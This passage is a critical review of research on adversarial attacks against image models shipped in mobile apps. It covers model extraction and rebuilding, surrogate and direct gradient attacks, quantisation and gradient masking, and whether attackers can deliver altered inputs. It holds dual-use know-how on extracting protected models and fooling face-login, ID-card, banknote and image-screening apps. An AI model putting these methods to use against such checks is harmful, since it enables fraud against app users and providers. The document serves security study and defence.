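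Huang and Chen also compare each result with that of the 2021 attack. They report that the new attack did 56.67% better on the skin-cancer app, which would mean the old one caused 30 errors in 50. For the banknote app they report an improvement of 143.48%, which would mean an earlier success rate of 23%, or an impossible 11.5 pictures out of 50. The traffic-sign comparison, "2.3 times better", also fits 23%, which is the average success rate that Huang and colleagues reported for ten other apps. Huang and Chen seem to have compared the banknote and traffic-sign results with that average instead of running the old attack on the same models. The laboratory tests are a better guide to the improvement because they used the same target for each attack.

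The attacks' success rates don't consistently rise or fall with the number of retrained layers. The fully retrained skin-cancer model made the most errors, followed by the traffic-sign model, whose copied layers were all frozen. The three apps do different tasks, so these results don't establish a general rule, but the skin-cancer result shows that a model with no frozen layers can still be easy to fool.

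The skin-cancer result is weaker evidence that the model inherited its weakness. Comparing parameters cannot show whether the developer retrained all of Google's weights or trained MobileNetV1's design from scratch. Even if the developer began with Google's weights, the model may simply be fragile. Melanomas and ordinary moles can look alike, and a classifier that barely separates them might change its answer after almost any disturbance. The old attack's 30 errors in 50, if Huang and Chen measured them on this model, would fit that explanation. Adding random noise of the same size to the same 50 pictures would have tested it.

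## A second large study with different results (2022)

Huang and Chen attacked only models they could match to a public network. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, started from every model they could find. They report that existing attack methods could directly defeat only 6.53% of the models, and that their own software raised the share to 47.35%. Both figures are well below the 71.7% that Huang and Chen reported for their 53 apps, but the studies counted different things and defined success differently.

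### 245 distinct models

Between May 2020 and October 2021, Deng and colleagues downloaded 62,583 apps, 22,632 of them from Google Play and the rest from other stores. Their software found 991 suspected models. Two weeks of checking by hand removed 31 files that weren't models, which left 960 models in 568 apps (0.9% of the apps downloaded). Only 245 of the models were distinct, and the researchers published these as a dataset called RWM.

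Of the 245 models, 177 were unprotected files for open-source frameworks. Another 60 also used open-source frameworks but had protection such as encryption. The last eight used closed frameworks from companies such as SenseTime, and the researchers could run them only inside the app. TFLite accounted for 128 of the 245.

Deng and colleagues classed 465 of the 960 models as image classifiers, whereas Almeida and colleagues had found only seven among 1,531 in April 2021. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Deng and colleagues inferred a model's task from words in the app. They treated "softmax", a common last step in networks, and any word beginning with "recog" as signs of a classifier, so a face recogniser could count as one. They also reviewed the 245 distinct models by hand and judged 20% to 30% of the tasks to be security-critical, including 23 models for face recognition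 and 14 for reading identity cards.

### Reading the input format and labels from the code

A model turns one list of numbers into another. An attacker who has only the model file may not know whether the app supplies pixel values from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1, or whether output 2 means a red light. With the wrong format, the model gives meaningless answers even to unaltered pictures, so its answers to altered ones don't show whether the attack works.

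Deng and colleagues built a tool, AdvDroid, to work out these details from the app's code. It first finds where the app runs the model. A developer can rename or encrypt the model file, but the app still has to call the framework's functions to load and run it. If the file is encrypted, AdvDroid tries to copy the decrypted model from memory, as Sun and colleagues did.

The tool then traces the data backwards to find where the input comes from and how the app prepares it. One app subtracts 127.5 from each pixel value and divides the result by 128.5, so its model receives values between about −1 and 1. The tool also traces the data forwards to find what the app does with the model's output. If the code displays a green light for output 1, a red one for 2 and a yellow one for 3, the tool has found the labels. When the researchers tested the results with known samples, 97% of the input sources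 and 91% of the output labels were correct.

Next, AdvDroid uses the labels to collect test pictures from public datasets and search engines. It also checks the labels against the model's outputs, counting only those with a confidence above 70%. Suppose 50 pictures produce output 3 above that confidence, and 45 of them came from a search for "tulip". That is 90%, above the tool's threshold of 80%, so it labels output 3 "tulip".

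Finally, the tool puts an altered picture into the running app in place of the normal input. This can reveal that the app runs an additional check, or that the model behaves differently inside the app than outside it.

### Where the 6.53% comes from

Deng and colleagues selected 50 test pictures per class for each model. They counted a model as successfully attacked if any of nine methods produced adversarial examples for at least 80% of its pictures. Huang and Chen had set no such minimum. For at least half of the ten models that Huang and colleagues attacked in 2021, even the best method would have fallen short of 80%. But Deng and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 16 steps out of 255, about three times as much as FGSM was allowed in 2021.

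| What the researchers had to do | Models | Defeated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the attack on the unprotected file as it was | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Adapt the input or output of an unprotected model | 156 | 80 | 51% |
| Copy a protected model from memory | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| Query a protected model inside the app | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Query a closed-framework model inside the app | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 245 | 116 | 47% |

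The 6.53% is 16 successfully attacked models out of 245, but only 21 of the 245 were ready to attack without further work. Five of those 21 withstood a direct attack, and the other 224 models needed adaptation or extraction first. The figure is therefore low almost entirely because of missing information, and it is very little evidence about robustness.

The 129 models with no successful attack are harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues state that they tested only image models because they had too few of the others, yet they calculate the success rate over all 245 distinct models, including those for sound and text. Image models made up 70% of the 960. If the same share holds for the distinct models, about 172 of them were image models, and the 116 successes amount to 67%. This is a rough estimate, because image models may have had more or fewer copies than the rest.

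Some attacks may also have failed because the researchers could not compute gradients on the target. The results by method suggest this:

| Method | Models listed | Models defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 204 | 86 |
| FGSM | 204 | 80 |
| DeepFool | 204 | 75 |
| PGD | 204 | 74 |
| BIM | 204 | 69 |
| Momentum iterative method | 204 | 65 |
| NES (estimates gradients from scores) | 245 | 43 |
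| Boundary Attack (uses only labels) | 245 | 33 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 68 | 12 |

Deng and colleagues call the first six methods white-box. With exact gradients, PGD should usually do at least as well as FGSM, because it takes many small steps within the same limit. On the 21 models that needed no adaptation, PGD defeated 16 and FGSM 14. But on the 156 models that needed adaptation, FGSM defeated 63 and PGD 52. This would be less surprising if the researchers had computed many of those images on a surrogate, since Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step attacks such as FGSM transfer somewhat better.

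The model counts support the same conclusion. The Carlini and Wagner attack defeated 80 unprotected models, but only 79 unprotected models used a framework other than TFLite. At least one of the 80 must therefore have been a TFLite model, and the researchers write that they could not compute gradients on TFLite models. They had adapted transfer attacks for TFLite, so the "white-box" results probably include some transfer attacks. If so, a failure could mean only that the surrogate was a poor match. Deng and colleagues thought it impossible to turn a TFLite model back into its original form, but Zhou and colleagues later showed that an attacker needs only a close equivalent that supports gradients.

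Deng and colleagues report average per-image success rates for only 20 models, which they say they selected randomly. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, about half that of the main test, FGSM succeeded on 86.8% of the images, DeepFool on 92.9%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack on 99.2%.

The last figure is surprisingly high. If the attack had fooled even one of the 20 models on less than 80% of its images, the average across models could not have exceeded 99.0%. It must therefore have defeated all 20, although it defeated only 86 of the 245 in the main test. A random draw of 20 models from the 245 would contain only defeated ones less than once in a hundred million draws.

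The researchers also retrained these 20 models to test defences, so they probably chose them from models they could retrain. If so, the rates suggest that on-device models rarely resist an attacker who has gradients and the correct input format. But if the researchers chose only from models they had already attacked successfully, the rates can't be applied to the others. The study doesn't show how many of the 129 models they failed to defeat were robust.

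### Quantisation and hidden gradients

Deng and colleagues could load 587 models outside an app, counting copies, and 238 of these (41%) were quantised, mostly to 8 bits. They took 20 unquantised models, made a quantised version of each and attacked both versions with the six gradient methods. With a budget of 0.02, success rates were 5 to 10% lower on the quantised versions (presumably percentage points). The Carlini and Wagner attack's success rate was only 1 or 2% lower.

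Quantised models may be harder to fool, or attackers may just find it harder to compute how to fool them. Quantisation rounds each value to a fixed step. With steps of 0.1, both 0.32 and 0.34 become 0.3, so a tiny change to the input has no effect and the gradient is zero. A change from 0.32 to 0.36 changes the result to 0.4, but the gradient at 0.32 is still zero. This effect, called gradient masking, hinders attacks that follow the model's own gradient, but images made in other ways can still fool the model.

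Deng and colleagues name gradient masking as the root cause of the lower rates, yet they conclude that quantisation makes models somewhat more robust. Their surrogate test gives more support to masking. A surrogate needed about 32,500 queries to a quantised model to match the success it reached on an unquantised one after 13,333. The gap narrowed with further queries, so an attacker would need more queries against a quantised model but could get nearly the same result.

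*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) had earlier found clear masking in a more extreme case, binary networks, whose weights can be only −1 or 1. PGD reduced a full-precision ResNet18 to 0% accuracy but left a version with binary weights at 17.91%, even after 20 random starts. Images computed on a full-precision network fooled the binary network more often than images computed on the binary network itself, whereas a truly robust network should have resisted both.

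The researchers traced the masking to vanishing gradients, not to the flat steps of rounding. One cause of vanishing gradients is an overconfident model. If a model with two classes scores the correct one 20 points higher, it gives the wrong class a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient of the usual loss nearly vanishes. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 reduces the lead to 2 points and raises that probability to 12%, without changing which class wins. When Gupta and Ajanthan rescaled the scores this way, their attacks succeeded almost every time.

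This may help explain why the Carlini and Wagner attack lost so little in the app study. The attack normally uses gradients, although Deng and colleagues suggest that it depends little on them. It usually compares the classes' raw scores instead of their probabilities, so high confidence doesn't flatten its gradient. But DeepFool also works with raw scores and seems to have lost more, so this can only be part of the explanation.

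The main evidence for real robustness comes from *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024), a study of small networks for microcontrollers, the simple chips in household devices and sensors. Costa and Pinto quantised the networks by the rules of TFLite's microcontroller version and found that 8-bit models were generally more robust than 32-bit ones. Adversarial images computed on the full-precision network also worked poorly against the quantised one. They attribute this partly to rounding, which can erase a small alteration or amplify a larger one. They caution that phones use a different kind of quantisation, so their results may not apply to apps.

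Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, used a different attack on two of the same networks. They sent 50,000 pictures to the quantised model, recorded its labels and used them to train an unquantised surrogate. They computed altered images on the surrogate, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, and tested them on the quantised model. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the full-precision version. The table compares their results on the ten-class CIFAR-10 model with Costa and Pinto's, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

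| Attack | Feedback from the target | Loss, 8-bit | Loss, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack (L-infinity) | Scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | Labels | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| PGD on trained surrogate | Labels | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM on trained surrogate | Labels | 35.3 | 33.7 |

ZOO and Square Attack, which rely on small changes in the target's scores, almost stopped working on the 8-bit model. The other attacks reduced the accuracy of both versions of the model by similar amounts. One would expect this if quantisation hid the information that score-based attacks need but left most of the weaknesses in place. *Breaking TinyML* describes its attack as specific to quantised hardware, but in these results it worked about equally well on both versions.

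Some of the robustness may still be real. Boundary Attack needed alterations of about 0.08 on the 8-bit model but only 0.01 on the full-precision one. The pictures may have been further from a class boundary in the 8-bit model, as Costa and Pinto believe, or the search may have been less efficient on that model and stopped at a larger alteration than necessary.

The second network that Huckelberry and colleagues attacked only decides whether a picture contains a person. FGSM reduced its accuracy by 12.7 points in the 8-bit version and 11.0 in the 32-bit version, while PGD reduced it by 10.4 points in the 8-bit version and 12.1 in the 32-bit version. The review *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) claims that surrogate attacks often work better on quantised models than on full-precision ones. Across these four comparisons, the two versions never differ by more than three points, and the larger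 drop isn't always in the same version.

In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested directly for masking in networks that interpret brain signals rather than images. PGD left one network with 42.39% accuracy at full precision and 42.08% after simulated 8-bit quantisation. When signals altered to attack one version were used on the other, they caused 98% to nearly 100% as much accuracy loss as a direct attack. On a real device, the quantised networks' predictions matched the simulation 95% to 98% of the time.

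The later evidence suggests that gradient masking caused much of the 5 to 10 point difference in the app study, though not necessarily all of it. None of these studies ran the test needed to settle the question. It would involve attacking each quantised image classifier from the apps with images from several sources, including a surrogate trained on that classifier's outputs, and comparing the best result with the best result against its unquantised version.

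### Surrogates trained on the app's own answers

Cao, Fan and colleagues had already attacked app models through surrogates in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), a year before Deng and colleagues published. They reused the ten apps from the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues but did not look at the models' weights or layers. They modified a copy of each app so that they could feed it pictures and record its labels. They then trained a new network, the surrogate, on those pictures and labels, used it to compute altered images, and gave these to the app's model.

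Cao and colleagues kept separate pictures for testing and used only those that the app's model had classified correctly. They also used far more pictures than the earlier study, which used ten per model. For the app that judges whether fruit has gone bad, they had 2,657 pictures.

They first compared 16 surrogate networks on this app. Surrogates from the VGG family, which are large and have an older design, fooled it on 47% to 57% of the images. The small networks, including MobileNetV2, fooled it on only 24% to 33%. This is surprising because the app's own model was a MobileNet, and one might expect a surrogate of a similar design to work best. Cao and colleagues think larger networks imitate the target better. Another possibility is that images computed on VGG networks transfer well to other designs.

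The main test used VGG11 and the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. They set the perturbation budget at 12 out of 255 because they found that people could see the alterations from 16 upwards. Deng and colleagues used 16 for their main count. The success rate ranged from 34.98% to 91.10% across the ten apps and averaged 66.60%.

At least four of the ten would therefore have fallen short of the 80% that Deng and colleagues required. This helps explain why a similar kind of attack looks much weaker in the later study, where surrogates defeated only 12 of 68 models. Those 68 were also protected or in closed frameworks, unlike the models in the ten apps.

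Cao and colleagues report that their attack outperformed the 2021 attack on eight of the ten apps, and by an average of 27.63 points across all ten. The fruit model was evidently less robust than its 2021 result suggested, when it made only four errors on 110 altered images. In the new tests with VGG11 and the momentum method, it misclassified 34% of the images with a budget of 4 steps and 71% with a budget of 20.

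Training the surrogates didn't take many pictures either. For the flower app, 367 were enough for a success rate of 28%, and with about 700 the surrogate reached 86% accuracy, after which more pictures helped little. But most of the training pictures came from well-known public collections, and the app's developers may have used some of the same ones. Cao and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained on the same data as the target can imitate it very well, and they advise developers to train on private pictures. Their attacks might succeed less often against a model trained that way.

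### When the base network is unknown

The earlier attacks began by finding a public network that resembled the app's model. Cao and colleagues skipped that step, used the same VGG11 design against every model, and did better on eight of the ten apps. An attacker who can query the model therefore doesn't need to know its base network, though knowing it may still help, since the 2021 attack did better on the other two apps.

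However, the comparison doesn't show that the base network's weights are unimportant. The surrogates had learned the apps' own classes, in some cases from thousands of pictures, while the 2021 attack used public networks without further training. A fairer comparison would have used Huang and Chen's two-class surrogates, which combined the base network's weights with some training on the app's task.

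Deng and colleagues could run 41 of the models only inside their apps. These models are a more realistic test because the researchers could not inspect their structure or weights. The attacks succeeded against 13 of the 41 (32%), including a model that recognised traffic lights for a dashboard-camera app. For that model, the researchers used 50,000 queries to train a MobileNet surrogate and then computed ten images, each meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Eight worked. Ten images is a small sample, but the test was stricter than most of the others on apps, which counted any wrong answer as a success.

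Not knowing the model's structure slows the attacker down. AdvDroid took an average of 69 minutes to attack a model using only its outputs, compared with less than ten minutes for a white-box attack. The researchers also allowed unlimited queries, which may be possible for someone who controls a copy of the app. Neither study reports separate results for models that developers trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether avoiding public networks altogether would make these attacks less successful.

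## Attacks computed on the app's own model (2023 to 2026)

A TFLite model doesn't provide gradients, so attackers in the earlier studies often had to compute their altered images on a surrogate. But the model file contains nearly everything needed to calculate them. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) described a tool that rebuilds an app's model in a framework that supports gradients, and Zhou and colleagues presented another, REOM, in April 2024. With such a tool, an attacker who can read the model no longer has to find its base network or train a surrogate.

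### How rebuilding restores the gradient

A network applies a series of operations to its input. With three operations,

M(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

By the chain rule of calculus, the rate at which M's answer changes with the image is the product of the rates for f₁, f₂ and f₃. To compute it, a framework needs the operations, their order (the computation graph) and their weights, all of which are in the model file. It also needs a rule for differentiating each operation, which PyTorch and Keras have but TFLite's runtime lacks. Rebuilding a model therefore means writing the same graph, with the same weights, in PyTorch or Keras.

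The file may leave out some of a layer's settings, but they can usually be inferred from the sizes of the layer's input and output. For instance, if a layer turns a 224 by 224 grid into a 112 by 112 one, its filter must move two pixels at a time. Wu and colleagues wrote a set of such rules.

Quantised models need extra work. The file stores each weight as a whole number q, along with a scale s and a zero point z, and the weight is approximately

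w ≈ s × (q − z)

With s = 0.02 and z = 128, a stored value of 178 stands for a weight of 1. Quantisation rounds away small differences between the developer's original weights, but the attacker doesn't need them because the app's model also works without them.

Many quantised models also round the values that pass between layers. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and because the chain rule multiplies gradients together, a single zero makes the whole product zero. REOM removes the rounding but keeps the scaling and the upper and lower limits, so the rebuilt model is a smooth approximation of the app's model. The attacker uses the rebuilt model to compute an altered image and then feeds that image to the original, where rounding may still cancel a very small change.

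### How many models REOM could rebuild

Zhou and colleagues extracted 244 TFLite models from Google Play apps. Existing tools converted only 16 of them (6.6%), while REOM converted 226 (92.6%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for which REOM found no close equivalent. REOM also converted nine of ten public models for Caffe2, another framework, compared with two for existing tools.

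The 92.6% applies only to models that the researchers could find and read. They started with 674 apps that contained TensorFlow code and found no usable model file in 430 of them. The 226 rebuilt models cover about a third of the candidate apps. Zhou and colleagues don't mention removing duplicate models, so a few popular models could account for many of the successes.

The watermarking tool THEMIS also has to rebuild an app's model before it can change the weights. More recently, it worked on 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%), according to the *SoK* review by Huang and colleagues. It failed when the decryption method was unknown or the app resisted modification.

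To check that the rebuilt models behaved like the originals, Zhou and colleagues gave both versions 100 random inputs. In most cases the outputs differed by less than 0.1% of their range, but some differed by up to 8%. They also tested nine image classifiers on real pictures, which is more informative because random inputs don't resemble photographs. The two versions' accuracy never differed by more than 1.36 percentage points.

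### Direct attacks and surrogate attacks on the same models

The researchers then attacked the nine classifiers with 10,000 pictures each, except the fruit model, for which they had 848. They counted only pictures that the app's model classified correctly before the attack.

For comparison, they found a similar public network for each model, retrained it on the model's task and used it as a surrogate. Like Huang and Chen's two-class version, each surrogate had the advantages of a related base network and some knowledge of the task. The table shows the percentage of pictures on which PGD caused an error under two L2 budgets.

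| What the model recognises | Direct, 0.01 | Surrogate, 0.01 | Direct, 1.0 | Surrogate, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.0 | 4.6 | 99.7 | 10.2 |
| Plants | 72.3 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 41.4 |
| Cassava diseases | 58.0 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 30.9 |
| Birds | 56.0 | 1.3 | 99.5 | 27.7 |
| Insects | 41.8 | 0.6 | 96.3 | 23.9 |
| Spoiled fruit | 2.9 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 4.0 |
| Skin cancers | 1.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |
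| Plant diseases | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| Sign language | 0.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 12.4 |
| Mean | 35.9 | 1.2 | 99.4 | 17.3 |

The direct attack did better than the surrogate attack on all nine models. It also did better with an intermediate budget of 0.1, averaging 51% compared with 5% for the surrogate attack. BIM gave almost the same results as PGD.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. Both numbers come from the ImageNet model. The first is for a surrogate attack with a budget of 1.0, and the second is for a direct attack with a budget of 0.01. At these budgets, the direct attack caused more errors on only five of the nine models, and the surrogate attack caused more on the other four.

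Some of the nine models came from the 2021 study by Huang and colleagues and others from TensorFlow Hub, so some may be public models that no developer had adapted for an app. The attack rates come from these nine hand-picked classifiers, not from the large collection of app models used to measure the conversion rate.

The researchers don't state the pixel scale, so it is hard to tell how visible the alterations were. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Changing n pixel values by one step each gives an L2 distance of 0.0039 × √n, so a limit of 0.01 would allow changes to at most six pixel values in the whole image. It would be surprising if so few changes fooled an ImageNet classifier 89% of the time. An attacker who feeds numbers straight into the model could use fractions of a step to spread the change over more pixel values, but an ordinary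 image file can't store fractions of a step.

The budget seems unlikely to be an average change per pixel value, because 1.0 would then be enough to turn black into white across the whole picture, and the surrogate attack should have caused far more errors than it did. The comparison between the two attacks at the same budget is more reliable than the claim about how small the alterations were.

The test may also have put the surrogates at a disadvantage. Abdelkader and colleagues had found that very small alterations transfer poorly even between networks trained on the same pictures. Zhou and colleagues also used 400 steps per image, although single-step attacks often transfer better. The earlier app studies used L2 budgets of 12 and 20. If Zhou and colleagues used the same scale, budgets that large might have narrowed the gap considerably, since the direct attack had almost no room left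 to improve.

The gap was even wider when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label. With a budget of 1.0, the direct attack, computed on the rebuilt model, succeeded 91% of the time on average, while the attack using Huang and Chen's surrogate succeeded 3% of the time. On the skin-cancer model, the rates were 99.9% and 4.2%.

A direct attack could achieve higher rates than these. On the fruit model, the targeted rate fell from 2.9% to 1.6% when the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so a well-tuned attack should have done at least as well with it.

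The fruit model is the clearest example of a low transfer rate giving a false impression of safety. It made only four errors in the 2021 attack, but what seems to be the same model misclassified 99.6% of the images from the direct attack.

### Recovering the app's own input processing

A rebuilt model is of little use without the right input format, so Wu and colleagues also recovered the code that prepares the picture and interprets the output. Their 2022 tool appears to be an early version of *TIM* (September 2024), which has the same lead authors. Both tools rebuild the model and its input and output code, and the researchers converted 100 distinct commercial models with each.

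Deng and colleagues had traced the same kind of code to work out details such as the pixel range. Wu and colleagues extracted the relevant statements and translated them into a program that runs on an ordinary computer, so a tester can prepare pictures exactly as the app does without understanding each step. Reconstruction took a median of 17 seconds per model.

One of their examples shows why exact preparation matters. Most apps keep each pixel's three colour values together when they pass a picture to the model, but one app sent all the values for one colour before starting on the next. A tester who assumed the usual order would have given that model a scrambled picture.

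The effect of an attack also depends on how the app uses the model's output. In another app, the model sorted the pixels of a picture into 21 classes, but the app displayed only those labelled as a person. If an attack made the model label a chair as a table, the user would see no difference.

The attack results come from the 2022 version. Wu and colleagues chose 100 models built with TensorFlow or TFLite and ran PGD on 20 pictures per model, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8 (presumably out of 255). They counted a classifier as vulnerable if its answer changed on more than 60% of the pictures, and used similar criteria for other tasks. They found 56 of the 100 models vulnerable, or 78 with a budget of 16. Doubling the number of steps raised the count by about 14%.

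Only 11 of the 100 models were classifiers. Another 54 changed the style of a picture and eight increased its resolution. For these 62, the researchers measured how much the attack changed the structure of the resulting picture. At least 18 of the 56 vulnerable models must have been among these 62, since there were only 38 others. The 56% can't be compared with the success rates for classifiers, because an attack on a photo filter may do no more than spoil a photograph.

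The 44 models that passed may not be robust either. Wu and colleagues used the mean squared difference between outputs as the loss for every kind of task, and attacks using a loss designed for each task might have found more weaknesses.

### Using an Android model against an iPhone app

Many developers publish the same app for Android and the iPhone. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined the iPhone versions, whose files are harder to obtain and analyse. According to the *SoK* review, they used the matching Android apps as surrogates for attacks on the iPhone models.

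If a developer has converted one trained network into both formats, an adversarial image computed on the rebuilt Android model is a nearly direct attack on the iPhone app. Some developers use different models on the two systems, for reasons that Hu and colleagues studied. The Android model is then an ordinary surrogate, though it has learned the same task, perhaps from the same pictures.

The substitution should also work the other way. Encrypting a model in the Android app would give little protection if an attacker could read the same weights in the iPhone version.

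### When the base network still matters

Large companies' models are also vulnerable. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted an image-screening model from one of Google's Android services and fooled it.

An attacker who can read and rebuild an app's model doesn't need a matching public network as a surrogate. The 2021 attack did, and the researchers found a match for only 43 of their 85 models. Developers can make a surrogate harder to find by training a network from scratch, but that doesn't help against an attacker who can rebuild the model itself.

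Models that inherit weights from a public network might still be easier to fool even when the attacker has exact gradients. The 2021 results seemed to suggest this. The skin-cancer model was the most similar to its base network and made the most errors, while the fruit model was the least similar to its own and made the fewest.

Zhou and colleagues probably tested both of these models, and the difference between them nearly disappeared. With budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, direct PGD fooled the skin-cancer model on 1.9%, 20.6% and 100% of the pictures, and the fruit model on 2.9%, 28.1% and 99.6%. If anything, the fruit model was slightly easier to fool. The large difference in 2021 may therefore have come mainly from how well each surrogate matched its target, and from pictures that the skin-cancer model already misclassified. Two models are too few to show whether this is true of apps in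 general.

A proper test would run the same direct attack on fine-tuned and independently trained app models with similar tasks and architectures. It would need a budget well below 1.0, because at 1.0 the direct attack fooled every model in Zhou and colleagues' test on at least 96% of the pictures. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues made this comparison, and the 2026 *SoK* review describes no study from 2025 or 2026 that did.

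The base network remains useful to an attacker who can't read the app's model. The *SoK* review names custom encryption and custom frameworks as the main obstacles to extraction. Wu and colleagues found 800 distinct models in about 15,000 popular apps, mostly from Chinese stores, and 428 of the models used companies' own frameworks or ones the researchers couldn't identify. Only 251 used TensorFlow or TFLite, the two frameworks on which the researchers tested their tool.

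If a model stays closed, the attacker has to go back to submitting pictures and training a surrogate on the answers. Knowing the base network can help the surrogate match the model better, and Wang and colleagues had shown that an attacker can identify the public network a model came from using only its scores. However, the closed models may be the least likely to have a public base network. Most of the 428 came from ByteDance's Volcengine or from SenseTime, and about 80% of those models detected features of faces or bodies. Companies that sell such models have the data and the motive to train their own networks.

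A public base network can also help an attacker get past the protection itself. Some systems for running language models on phones keep part of the computation in a protected area of the hardware and disguise the weights they process outside it. Huang and colleagues' review describes ArrowMatch, a 2025 attack that recovers the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public network. It depends on fine-tuning leaving the weights pointing in nearly the same directions as before. The same resemblance might expose image classifiers that disguise their weights this way, but the attack in the review was on language models.

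## Whether an attacker could deliver the altered input (2022 to 2026)

The success rates in the app studies measure how often a model errs after receiving an altered picture. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could get such a picture into an app on someone else's phone. In 2022 Huang and Chen argued that attacks against on-device models severely threaten users, because apps rely on these models for medical diagnosis, driving assistance and face recognition.

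Yujin Huang, first author of that paper and the 2021 study, also led the *SoK* review of July 2026, which reached more cautious conclusions. Huang and colleagues call control over the input "a strong and less practical assumption", because users normally decide what their apps receive. They consider extracting a model much more realistic, but an attacker who has the model still doesn't control another person's pictures. They describe manipulating the input and distributing a modified app as impracticable and detectable once the app is on users' phones.

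They argue for this objection but do not test whether an attacker could deliver the altered input. The objection applies to some apps more than others. A driver controls the phone's camera but not what someone has stuck on a road sign, and in other apps the user is the person with a reason to cheat.

### Users who want to deceive their own app

Some apps check a user's identity, for example by recognising a face or reading an identity card. Someone who deceives such an app might get into another person's account or open one under a false name. Deng and colleagues give face login and money transfers that start with a bank card scan as examples of security-critical uses.

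An attacker who owns the phone can easily control the input. They have a copy of the model and may be able to give the app a picture file without using the camera. Deng and colleagues did this on phones they controlled when they tested altered pictures in running apps.

However, someone with that much control may have an easier option, such as changing the app so that it ignores the model's answer. An altered picture is more useful if the company also looks at it, for instance when an employee later reviews the photograph of an identity card, because the picture then has to fool the model and still look normal to a person. The success rates in the app studies count wrong answers from models, so they don't measure how often an attacker would pass a complete identity check.

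Criminals have a motive to deceive face checks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a fraud in which criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. The deepfakes imitated the responses of a live person. This technique differs from adding a small perturbation to a picture, and the criminals didn't need to know the model's weights.

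### Picture files sent by someone else

An attacker could also send an altered picture to another person whose phone runs a model on it. The attacker gains if the model would otherwise have blocked the picture or warned the recipient. One such model is the Google image-screening model that Guyomard and colleagues fooled. The attacker needs a copy of the model to prepare the picture but doesn't need access to the recipient's phone.

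The skin-cancer and banknote apps fit this case poorly, because their users normally take the photographs themselves. An attacker would have to replace a photograph on the user's phone, and anyone able to do that could probably do other damage more easily. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that altering a hospital scan without detection takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's record, which achieves the same result.

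A picture may also change before it reaches the model, because many services compress images and apps shrink them to the size the model expects. Compression tends to discard fine detail, which can include the perturbation. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) judged black-box attacks on whether the alteration survived compression and escaped both automatic detection and human notice. They found that existing methods that did well on one of these tended to do worse on the others. Their method, ECLIPSE, blurs its estimates of the gradient, which presumably produces smoother changes that compression is less likely to remove. They tested it on a public image collection, so their results don't show how well it would work against apps.

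Shrinking a picture can remove a perturbation almost completely, but only if the attacker hasn't allowed for it. Suppose an app reduces a photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging. Each pixel in the small picture then represents, on average,

(4,032 / 224) × (3,024 / 224) = 18 × 13.5 = 243

pixels in the original. If the attacker changes each original pixel value up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the average typically moves by only 0.02 / √243 ≈ 0.0013. That is about a third of one step in an ordinary image file. If the attacker moves all 243 values in the same direction, the full change of 0.02 survives.

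An attacker who supplies the image file can overcome resizing by planning for it, but has to know how the app shrinks its pictures. Wu and colleagues showed that the resizing code can be recovered from the app. Compression by a messaging service may be harder to predict, since the service can change its settings.

### Altered objects in front of the camera

If the attacker alters a physical object, the user can deliver the attack by photographing it. The attacker needs a copy of the app and access to the object, but not access to the user's phone.

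The banknote app offers the clearest financial motive. In Huang and Chen's published example, it read a 500-rupee note as 2,000 rupees. A buyer who could cause that error with a real note could pay a blind seller 500 rupees and receive credit for 2,000. But the published attack altered a digital picture. The buyer would need an alteration that still worked on paper, under the seller's lighting and at whatever angle the seller held the phone. A printed copy of a 2,000-rupee note might fool the app without any adversarial attack, although the seller might notice that the paper felt wrong.

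The likely attacker of a road sign is a vandal, who gains no money. Covering the sign would be simpler than using an adversarial sticker and would affect every driver. The sticker would mislead only the app, and a driver who looked at the sign could still read it, so the danger depends on how much the driver relies on the phone.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues fooled a phone app with a printed picture of a washing machine. This is direct evidence that a perturbation can survive printing and a phone's camera, but we can't tell from one picture how often this would work on banknotes or road signs.

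In slides for a security talk about road signs, Hammel says that an attack with a small perturbation needs white-box access to the model and "bit-perfect input", meaning that every pixel value arrives exactly as the attacker computed it. An attacker can get white-box access from a readable model file by rebuilding the model to provide gradients. A camera can't deliver bit-perfect input, because noise and changes of angle alter the pixel values. The slides contain no large experiment, though, and the washing machine example shows that exact input isn't always necessary.

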